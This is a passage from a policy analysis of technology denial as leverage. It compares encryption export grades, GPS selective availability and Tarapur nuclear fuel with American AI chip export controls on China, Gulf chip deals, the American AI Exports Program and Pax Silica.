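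AI, like encryption, can be sold in a strong version at home and a weak one abroad, but the strong version of AI is far more expensive to reproduce. A competent programmer could write strong encryption from a published description, whereas training a frontier model requires huge amounts of compute. Withholding a frontier model should therefore work better than withholding encryption did, at least while no comparable model is free to download.

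### Satellite navigation

Each satellite in the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the US military developed, broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver calculates its location from how long signals from several satellites take to reach it. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem 30 metres nearer or farther than it is.

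From March 1990 the American military deliberately introduced errors into civilian GPS signals, a practice it called "selective availability". It was originally named "accuracy denial", according to Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000). The military varied the satellites' clock signals and altered the data about their orbits, according to the American government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*. The changes followed a code that allowed authorised military receivers to remove them. Civilian receivers could be wrong by about 100 metres horizontally, and the errors varied in a way that prevented users from quickly averaging them out.

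The military could adjust the error at any time. It set the error to zero in September 1990 for the campaign against Iraq, in which many American troops had to rely on civilian receivers, and restored it in July 1991. Users also found a way to correct the error. A station at a precisely known location can compare its true position with the one GPS gives and broadcast the correction to nearby receivers, which reduces the error to between 1 and 7 metres. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, correcting errors that the US military had introduced.

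The United States stopped degrading GPS signals at midnight on 1 May 2000. The expected error fell from 100 metres to 12 metres or less for 95 per cent of the time, according to Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000). In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited assessments that the change would hardly affect national security. He added that the United States had shown it could deny the signals in one region while leaving them on elsewhere. In 2007 the United States decided to buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the degradation feature.

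### Was India refused GPS in 1999?

Many Indian accounts trace the country's own navigation satellites to the 1999 Kargil War, in which India drove Pakistani troops from mountain posts in Kashmir, but they disagree about what the United States refused. EurAsian Times' *Backstabbed During Pakistan War, India ‘Ditches’ US GPS* reports that India lost access to GPS. ThePrint's *India’s NavIC is not fully functional even after 27 years* (2026) reports that the United States would not let India use GPS to find Pakistani positions. GPS could not have supplied that information, because its satellites only broadcast signals and do not record who receives them or where. A request about enemy positions would make more sense if it was for satellite photographs.

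The claim that the United States denied India GPS during the Kargil war is thinly documented. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* relies on a Times of India article published 15 years after the war. Lele (2016), an analyst and former Indian Air Force officer, knew of no official public information confirming a denial. Good evidence also suggests that the ordinary civilian signal remained available. Lambeth's *Airpower at 18,000’* (2012) quotes the Indian air commander, who recalled buying hand-held GPS sets on the open market and fitting them in aircraft. Pilots then released their bombs at a set distance from the target's coordinates. The United States may have refused India the more accurate military signal or some other intelligence, but it did not switch off GPS over Kargil.

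The belief has still mattered. The Chennai Centre for China Studies quotes S. Ramakrishnan, then director of an Indian space centre, describing the denial of such services as "a way of arm twisting". India approved its own regional system, now called NavIC, in 2006 at a cost of $210 million, and the cost had reached $528 million by 2014, according to The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network*. NavIC has not made India independent of foreign systems. In 2026 the failure of an atomic clock left it with three working navigation satellites, one short of the minimum, and the Indian military still relies on GPS and its Russian counterpart, GLONASS.

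Richer powers did better by building their own systems. The Indian think tank CAPS (2021) attributes GLONASS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou partly to America's ability to degrade or deny GPS. Fear of degradation cannot be the whole explanation, since the Soviet Union began GLONASS before 1990 and European governments committed to Galileo in 2002, two years after the United States stopped degrading GPS. Galileo opened to the public in 2016, and BeiDou achieved global coverage in 2020. Many phones now use several systems at once, so the United States has far less power over civilian users than it had in the 1990s.

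A hosted AI model resembles GPS in that its operator can degrade or withdraw it after users have come to depend on it. But GPS is a one-way broadcast, so the United States could discriminate only by region or type of receiver, while an AI provider can discriminate by account. Degrading an AI model could also be harder to detect, because a customer who gets slightly worse answers may blame the question, whereas anyone at a known location could measure a GPS error. However, users of an American model can already switch to a Chinese one, while GPS users had no good substitute for years.

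### Fuel for Tarapur

The United States supplied India with two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, and agreed in 1963 to fuel them with enriched uranium for 30 years. In return, India accepted safeguards, meaning inspections and records to show that none of the material went into weapons. Some American officials saw the trade itself as a form of control. Sarkar (2018) quotes the view that taking the lead in supplying reactors would give Washington "the opportunity to exercise the maximum control", since another seller might ask for weaker safeguards.

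In May 1974 India exploded what it called a peaceful nuclear device. The plutonium came from a Canadian-supplied reactor, not from Tarapur, so Tarapur had not failed its inspections. The test still shook American confidence in such arrangements. Dean Rust, then an official at the US arms control agency, calls it "kind of a rude awakening" in ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India’s Nuclear Test May 1974* (2015).

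American fuel began to arrive late. A statement to the Parliament of India (1978) records that 7.6 tonnes due in September 1977 had been delayed while Congress considered a non-proliferation bill, even though President Carter had promised India's parliament in January 1978 that the fuel would come. Congress passed the law in March 1978. After a transition period, it required countries that bought American nuclear fuel to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, arguing that its contract covered only Tarapur. Carter approved more fuel in 1980 over the objections of the US nuclear regulator, but the two governments settled the dispute in 1982 by agreeing that France would take over as supplier. French fuel arrived in May 1983.

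The United States had demanded inspection of India's whole nuclear programme but obtained only the continued inspection of Tarapur. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In the 1980s the Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* argued that Washington was hardly using its controls, and that strong joint pressure with India's other suppliers might still keep the programme peaceful. That is possible, because the United States never fully carried out its threat and itself helped to arrange the substitute fuel supply. Tarapur was also a poor place to apply pressure. Cutting off its fuel threatened the electricity supply around Bombay but not the source of India's plutonium, and most of the reactors India built later ran on natural uranium, which needs no enrichment.

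The United States had more success with other countries. It responded to the test by creating the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. Italy, Japan and South Korea also ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty within about two years, and O'Mahoney (2020) finds that the test had energised the treaty's supporters in the United States and elsewhere. Offering India nuclear cooperation later achieved part of what denying it had not. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to work for full civil nuclear cooperation with India, which then agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection but kept its weapons.

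AI access resembles nuclear fuel because the customer needs a continuing supply and the supplier can attach conditions to it. Used fuel contains plutonium, and the United States insisted on a say in whether India extracted it, much as AI companies forbid distillation, in which customers train rival models on their outputs. But AI has no system of international inspection. Inspectors can weigh uranium and count fuel rods, but no agency checks what foreign customers do with a model's answers, and the provider sees only what passes through its own computers. AI also has no suppliers' group that includes both the United States and China, so a customer refused by one could turn to the other, just as one willing seller was enough to keep India's Tarapur plant running.

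### An export grade of AI

An essay in Chicago Policy Review borrows the language of the encryption controls to predict "export-grade intelligence", in which different countries would receive different versions of the same American models. The best versions might stay in the United States, while allies got ones that were delayed, monitored or easier to revoke. The essay compares this with arms sales, in which the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced equipment and sold allies something slightly less capable. But a fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, while a provider can keep changing a hosted model. The essay predicts that Japan, Britain, Australia and some European countries will bargain for better versions, shorter delays and guarantees against a sudden cut-off.

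This is still largely a forecast. The June 2026 order cut foreigners off completely for 18 days, so it was closer to switching off GPS than to degrading it. Anthropic does sell a strong and a weaker version of one model, but the company made that separation itself. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) explains that Fable is a constrained form of Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

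An export-grade model would also be more useful than export-grade encryption was. A 40-bit key gave almost no protection against a determined attacker, but a model somewhat below the frontier can still translate contracts and write most software. The two are more alike in computer security, where a defender may be little better off than someone with a 40-bit key if an attacker's model can find flaws that the defender's model misses.

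Any limit on AI exports would need constant revision. The 40-bit rule became harder to defend as computers grew faster, and a fixed ceiling on AI would soon cover models that anyone could download. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 1996 key-length calculations, thinks the government's action over Fable will not help, because the danger comes from the general rise in AI capabilities rather than any one model.

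Chicago Policy Review proposes that Washington agree on rules with its allies in advance and revoke access only in emergencies. In return, the allies would accept common security standards and limits on passing the technology on. Such a promise may be hard to make believable, as GPS shows. Clinton ended the degradation of the GPS signal in 2000, but the satellites could still degrade it, and his policy became permanent only with the 2007 decision to buy satellites without that feature. An AI provider can give up its power to refuse prompts in the same way only by handing over the model's weights.

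## American chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to stop China from buying or making the chips that developers use to train frontier models. Officials have to decide which chips are too powerful before they are sold, because the government cannot degrade a chip after delivery as it once degraded GPS. They have changed the threshold repeatedly. In November 2026 they also began to regulate American chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

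### Why advanced chips are a chokepoint

In 2025, Nvidia had more than 80 per cent of the market for AI chips by most estimates, and TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the smallest features on a chip. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had the largest share in 2025.

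These companies answer to several governments, but most are also subject to American law. The "foreign direct product" rules cover goods made abroad with American technology, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American machines or design software. For EUV machines, Washington relied on persuasion, working with the Dutch government in 2019 to keep them out of China.

That restriction has held. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in 2026 that China still could not make 5-nanometre chips at scale (smaller numbers mean a more advanced process) and had almost no domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory. The committee wants tighter controls, and it contrasts EUV with the older deep ultraviolet machines, which most Chinese factories could still buy. China's share of ASML's sales of those older machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024.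 Chinese chipmakers were stockpiling them, much as oil importers stockpile oil, except that a lithography machine can keep making chips for years.

### Thresholds, and chips designed to pass them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule required a licence for chips that reached two thresholds at once. One was computing performance:

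P = T × b

Here *T* is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold for *P* was 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so *P* = 312 × 16 = 4,992. The other threshold was 600 gigabytes a second for the links between chips, which the A100 met exactly. These links matter because developers spread the training of one model over thousands of chips. The same rule restricted equipment for China's advanced chip factories and stopped Americans from helping those factories without a licence.

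Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with slower links between chips, and then the H800, which had more than three times the threshold performance but was legal because its links were also slow enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, used 2,048 H800s to train the model behind its January 2025 breakthrough.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It dropped the link-speed test and added a test of performance density, which is *P* divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each stayed below the performance threshold. Nvidia then designed the H20, with *P* = 2,368, just under a lower threshold of 2,400. Its density was about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with that performance. But the H20 had faster memory than the H100, Nvidia's leading chip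 at the time, so it was good at running trained models, which often depends more on memory than on calculation.

| Nvidia chip | Performance (P) | Link speed (GB/s) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until autumn 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free until autumn 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, then under licence |
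| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from January 2026 |

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

By then Chinese companies were obtaining chips through third countries, and the Biden administration tried to regulate chip exports worldwide. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS published a week before Biden left office, sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country had a quota of 790 million in total *P*, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A country could double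 its quota by making an agreement with Washington.

Chip companies objected, as did many governments, including some that had thought of themselves as American partners. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, then negotiated chip sales country by country, notably with the Gulf states. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

### Reversals over the H20 and H200

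In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The administration promised the licences in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the American government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

China's internet regulator then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 chip contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders control it, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. By October, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

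In December 2025 Trump offered a much better chip, the H200. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with *P* below 21,000. This made the H200 eligible for review, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation. Sellers had to respect volume caps, screen their customers and have the chips tested in the United States. Bringing the chips into the country also let the government charge a 25 per cent import tariff rather than an export tax, which the US Constitution forbids.

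Beijing first held up H200 chips at customs, then approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The House committee cites reports that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese companies. It also quotes Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, on Beijing's motive: "The purpose of importing is to catch up better".

American supporters of these sales hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) found that the H200 would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not seem to be changing China's drive to build its own chips. Beijing can approve imports selectively or make them conditional on purchases of Chinese chips, and a government that can refuse imports keeps much of the control that the exporter hoped to gain by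 offering them.

### Gallium, graphite and rare earths

China also controls materials that American industry needs. In July 2023 it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and optics, would require licences. It did the same for graphite in October 2023, three days after BIS released its revised chip rule. In December 2024, one day after the memory controls, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

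Rare earths gave China more power. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply of these metals and makes a similar share of the strong magnets that contain them, which are used in cars, missiles and wind turbines. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made with them. The immediate cause was Trump's tariffs, not the American chip controls. Within weeks carmakers were running short of magnets, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week.

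In October 2025, after Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, China announced a wider licensing system. It copied the American method of claiming authority over goods made abroad. Foreign manufacturers would need a Chinese licence to export some goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

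The earlier rules did not prevent Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. The Commerce Department's view that cloud computing falls outside export law dated from advice that BIS gave in 2009 and confirmed in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House committee cites reports that Alibaba was training its Qwen models in South-East Asian data centres, and that ByteDance was using about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud.

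The new rule leaves the old advice partly in place. It regulates the chips instead of the rental service, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered chip, in any country, needs a licence if they know that two conditions hold:

1. The chip will go into a data centre that provides computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

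2. The computing provided to those companies exceeds a total *P* of 12 million. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

An H100 has a *P* of about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company. Their total *P* is 7.9 million, so the operator needs no licence under this test. If the customer later wants 800, the total rises to 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence for the change of use, even though no chip has moved. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s would total about 47 times the threshold even if each were no better than an H100.

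Operators that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as monthly. The exemption makes it easier for an American cloud company to expand in Malaysia than for a Malaysian one.

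Stan reports another exemption, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The rule also makes it harder for factories to show that a chip designed for a company in one of the restricted countries falls below the control limits. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Enforcement will depend heavily on what operators know about their customers. A Chinese developer could divide its work among unconnected data centres or rent through a company that hides its ownership, though either would make it harder to train one large model.

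### Bills before Congress in December 2026

Congress was preparing to write stricter controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three measures as of 9 December:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
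- The Chip Security Act aims to stop smuggling by making companies verify where their chips are. The News International's *US defense bill proposes new AI chip export curbs on China* (2026) describes this as location tracking.
- The Match Act would control the most important chipmaking machines for the whole of China, no longer factory by factory, and would press allies to do the same. Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) reports an exception for factories that Samsung and SK already run in China.

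The House was due to vote within days. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. This time senators of both parties had questioned Huang about the diversion of chips to China. Beijing called the three bills a threat to global supply chains when they first moved towards inclusion in the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

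### Are Chinese developers short of computing power?

Chinese developers have been fairly open about their shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20 per cent. He said that serving existing customers used most of his team's computing power, while American rivals could devote far more to research.

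Segal puts China's share of the world's AI computing at about 15 per cent, which fits these complaints. But the figure counts chips by location, so it leaves out the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also doesn't show how much of China's low share is due to the controls and how much to higher spending by American companies.

China makes few advanced AI chips itself. American officials, cited by the House committee, estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 in 2025. Its leading model, the Ascend 910C, performs roughly as well as the H100 of 2022, so the 400,000 H200s that Beijing approved would equal at least two years of Huawei's production at that rate. Huawei's chips also contained foreign-made parts. TSMC made nearly three million of the processor's main components for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which passed them to Huawei. Each 910C contains two of these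 components, so there could have been enough for almost 1.5 million chips, before losses in assembly and if Huawei could get the memory.

Estimates of smuggling are much rougher. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutions give a firmer but lower count because they include only the people who were caught. In Los Angeles, prosecutors accused two Chinese nationals of sending at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia. A much larger case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia chips in deals reportedly worth $12 billion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American prosecutors allege that Megaspeed helped divert technology to China,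 and the company denies wrongdoing.

The most capable Chinese models may have depended on chips outside China. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and used others in Thailand, probably for training. He also accused the company of distilling American models, according to ChinaTechNews's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Stan's *White House* (2026) reports that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment and that Huang disagreed with Kratsios.

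There is some early evidence of what the November rule on rented chips will do. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot, who said the company expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had already missed its November date for a new flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. One source thought the chip rule could delay the release into 2027. These forecasts are anonymous and were made within days of the rule's start, and the companies may yet find other suppliers. Still, if a rule on rented chips can double a leading laboratory's release interval, the laboratory had depended heavily on those chips, and the earlier controls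 had left open the most important route to computing power.

### Whether the controls are worth keeping

The House committee argues that the controls worked where governments applied them early and to the whole country, as with EUV machines, and that China's successes came from exploiting gaps in them. In its view, China could not have a competitive AI industry without foreign machines, memory, rented chips and the outputs of American models. It adds that memory and TSMC's packaging capacity are scarce, so every H200 sent to China uses supply that American companies want. The scarcity also means that refusing Chinese customers costs Nvidia less than it would if demand were weaker.

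Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. Demand is so strong that smugglers will get around the controls. Developers can improve models through better algorithms, as DeepSeek did. And countries benefit from AI by using it widely, and smaller models on ordinary chips are often good enough for that. The article also says Washington's policy shifts have made it hard for allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to plan.

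Smuggling undermines the controls less than Chatham House suggests, because even leaky controls raise prices and limit quantities. The DeepSeek example is also doubtful. DeepSeek's engineers were ingenious, but they used H800s, which were far more powerful than anything the revised rule allowed. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, since an American laboratory can adopt a published method and run it on a larger scale. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese computing and proposes adding checks on cloud customers and on access to models, so its objection is to relying on chips alone.

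The argument about wide use is harder to answer. A delay of some months may be valuable if the aim is to keep China from having the best model for cyberattacks or weapons research, but a shortage of the very best chips may do little to hold back China's economy. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Washington has never settled what the controls should achieve or how to measure success.

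Critics also say that the controls have pushed China to build its own chips. Beijing had already set that goal in 2015, seven years before the first rule. But the controls, and later Beijing's own refusals of Nvidia chips, gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. That probably sped up the switch to Chinese chips, though it left Chinese developers with worse chips in the meantime.

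### The six questions, and what Washington got in return

| Question | AI chips | Chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|
| How concentrated is supply? | One designer and one manufacturer dominate, both within reach of American law | One Dutch company for EUV; a few American, Japanese and Dutch companies for most other advanced tools |
| Can the state exclude one user? | Partly: buyers have used smugglers, front companies and rented chips | Yes for EUV; for other machines, officials struggle to check which factory has them |
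| How good and how quick is the substitute? | Huawei's best chip is years behind Nvidia's, and numbers are limited | Older machines can make 7-nanometre chips; nothing Chinese yet replaces EUV in mass production |
| How soon does harm begin? | Over months, as rivals buy newer chips; at once for rented chips | Over years |
| What does denial cost the supplier? | Nvidia's Chinese sales, and Chinese controls on minerals | Sales in the largest market for such machines |
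| Is a demand attached? | Not in 2022; some later restrictions became part of trade talks | No |

The 2022 controls were protective denial. Washington named nothing that China could do to have them lifted. Three later exchanges look more like bargaining.

In May 2025, while China was restricting rare earths, the United States required licences for sales of chip-design software to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after the two governments agreed that rare-earth exports would resume. The H20 licences followed later that month. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they were part of the same deal over magnets, although Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had denied in June that the United States was exchanging chips for rare earths. In November 2025 Washington suspended the extension of its blacklist for a year, and China suspended its October rules on rare earths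 for the same period.

So the United States has traded controls for concessions, but each time China only eased a restriction it had imposed weeks or months before. These trades have produced no known change in China's military or foreign policy. China responded to the first chip rules with little more than licence requirements for minor metals, but it later found that threatening rare earth supplies was enough to win concessions from Washington.

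## Chips and AI systems offered to partners

The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and a month later it agreed to let the Gulf states buy far better chips. It has since created two wider schemes that also use access as an inducement, the American AI Exports Program and Pax Silica. In the Gulf, the inducement depended on earlier restrictions, because American companies have needed a licence since October 2023 to sell advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia or Qatar.

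### The Gulf agreements

The agreement with the UAE centres on a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. According to early reports summarised by EnterpriseAM, the country would receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until 2027. One fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, and the rest to American companies operating there. In Saudi Arabia the main buyer is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up the same month. Nvidia said it would sell Humain several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000.

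Licences came more slowly. Washington granted the first in October 2025, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for the UAE, but only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025) notes that none of these chips were for G42. American operators received licences first. Microsoft said that autumn that it had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the UAE. In November the Commerce Department approved up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s each for G42 and Humain, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

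| Country | Announced or reported | Approved | Promised in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Up to 500,000 chips a year, one fifth for G42 | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42, plus separate licences for American operators | $1.4 trillion of investment over ten years |
| Saudi Arabia | Several hundred thousand chips over five years for Humain | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain | $600 billion of investment, later raised to almost $1 trillion |
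| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce has agreed to authorise the full number | An "economic partnership" worth at least $1.2 trillion |

The approved quantities are small compared with the plans. An advanced chip needs roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so 35,000 chips would draw about 70 megawatts, or 140 if "GB300" refers to the pair of processors that Nvidia sells as a unit. Either way, the chips under G42's licence would use less than 3 per cent of the Abu Dhabi campus's planned power capacity.

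Deliveries are further behind. The first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE by May 2026, a year after the agreement, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. The embassy expected the campus's first 500 megawatts to start operating during 2026. Humain's licence sets a ceiling and does not show how many chips have arrived. Qatar's deal dates only from 23 November 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) set out the terms. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's new name for AI.)

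American companies will run most of this computing. The largest project on the Abu Dhabi campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank (G42, 2025). OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. In Qatar, American companies will use up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips in their own data centres, and the state AI company QAI will get up to 100,000. Washington can therefore give orders directly to the operators of most of the chips, but it relies on licence conditions for the chips that G42, Humain and QAI control.

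The Qatari deal, like the earlier Gulf ones, has rules on physical access to the chips, remote access and checking customers' identities, and BIS will monitor compliance. According to Emirates7, G42 will run its chips under the Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that it developed and the Commerce Department approved. Guards and locks stop people from taking the chips, but the rules on remote access and identity checks matter more against a Chinese developer, who could train a model in Abu Dhabi without touching the hardware.

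The investment pledges deserve some scepticism. The $1.2 trillion in the Qatari partnership is more than five times Qatar's annual output. Gulf funds were also buying American assets long before 2025, so part of the promised money would probably have come anyway. The UAE made a more specific commitment, which officials can check. It agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

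### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program through Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October. It aims to sell "full-stack" packages. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* lists their components as chips and servers, cloud and networking services, systems for preparing data, models, and security software. A package must also include applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

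One company, the anchor, recruits others to supply the layers it lacks. This consortium then applies to the Commerce Department to have its package designated as a government-supported export. Salesforce, an American business software company, anchors one such consortium. According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), the package runs on Salesforce's own cloud system using American infrastructure. Salesforce's subsidiary Informatica looks after the customer's data, and the AI agents can use models from Salesforce or other companies. Chinese companies and technologies are ineligible, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), but this exclusion does not extend to the buyer's other systems.

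American commercial diplomats offer foreign governments and companies a "menu" of designated packages. If a buyer chooses one, BIS reviews the export licences faster and the Commerce Department refers the project to federal lenders. Designation itself brings no money, but the executive order lists loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank, equity and political risk insurance from the government's development finance agency, and grants for feasibility studies. With a guarantee, for example, a commercial bank could lend a foreign ministry the money to buy a data centre, and the American government would bear most of the loss if the ministry did not repay.

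Companies submitted 78 applications by the 30 June 2026 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 consortia, under 19 anchor companies including Microsoft and IBM. From 30 November companies could also apply for support on a single deal, supplying only the layers the customer wanted.

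Countries do not sign up to the program, and foreign governments need do nothing under it except buy. The November announcement named sellers, but *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (IANS, 2026) points out that being selected is not the same as having an export contract. *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had warned in June that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A country that could have bought the same package without Washington's help has no reason to concede anything for it. Cheap finance is therefore a real inducement for a country that could not otherwise afford a data centre, while a faster licence is only a small one for a rich buyer that would have received a licence anyway.

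### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, Latin for "silicon peace", is a State Department initiative on the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven countries signed its non-binding declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). They include the UAE, Qatar, India, Germany and the European Union. Taiwan, the home of TSMC, takes part only as an observer.

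In *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the signatories accept that they should depend less on risky suppliers and trade more with reliable ones. They also say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack", which does not guarantee any particular chip or model.

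Partners made further commitments in two later documents. In June 2026, 35 countries endorsed a statement on "AI opportunity", committing themselves to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", in the words of MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). On 15 November, ten governments, including those of the UAE, Qatar and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, according to Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, including one on technology security. Qatar got its chip deal eight days later. The timing is consistent with a policy of rewarding partners who cooperate on security, but it doesn't prove one, since Washington and Doha had been discussing technology and investment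 since May 2025.

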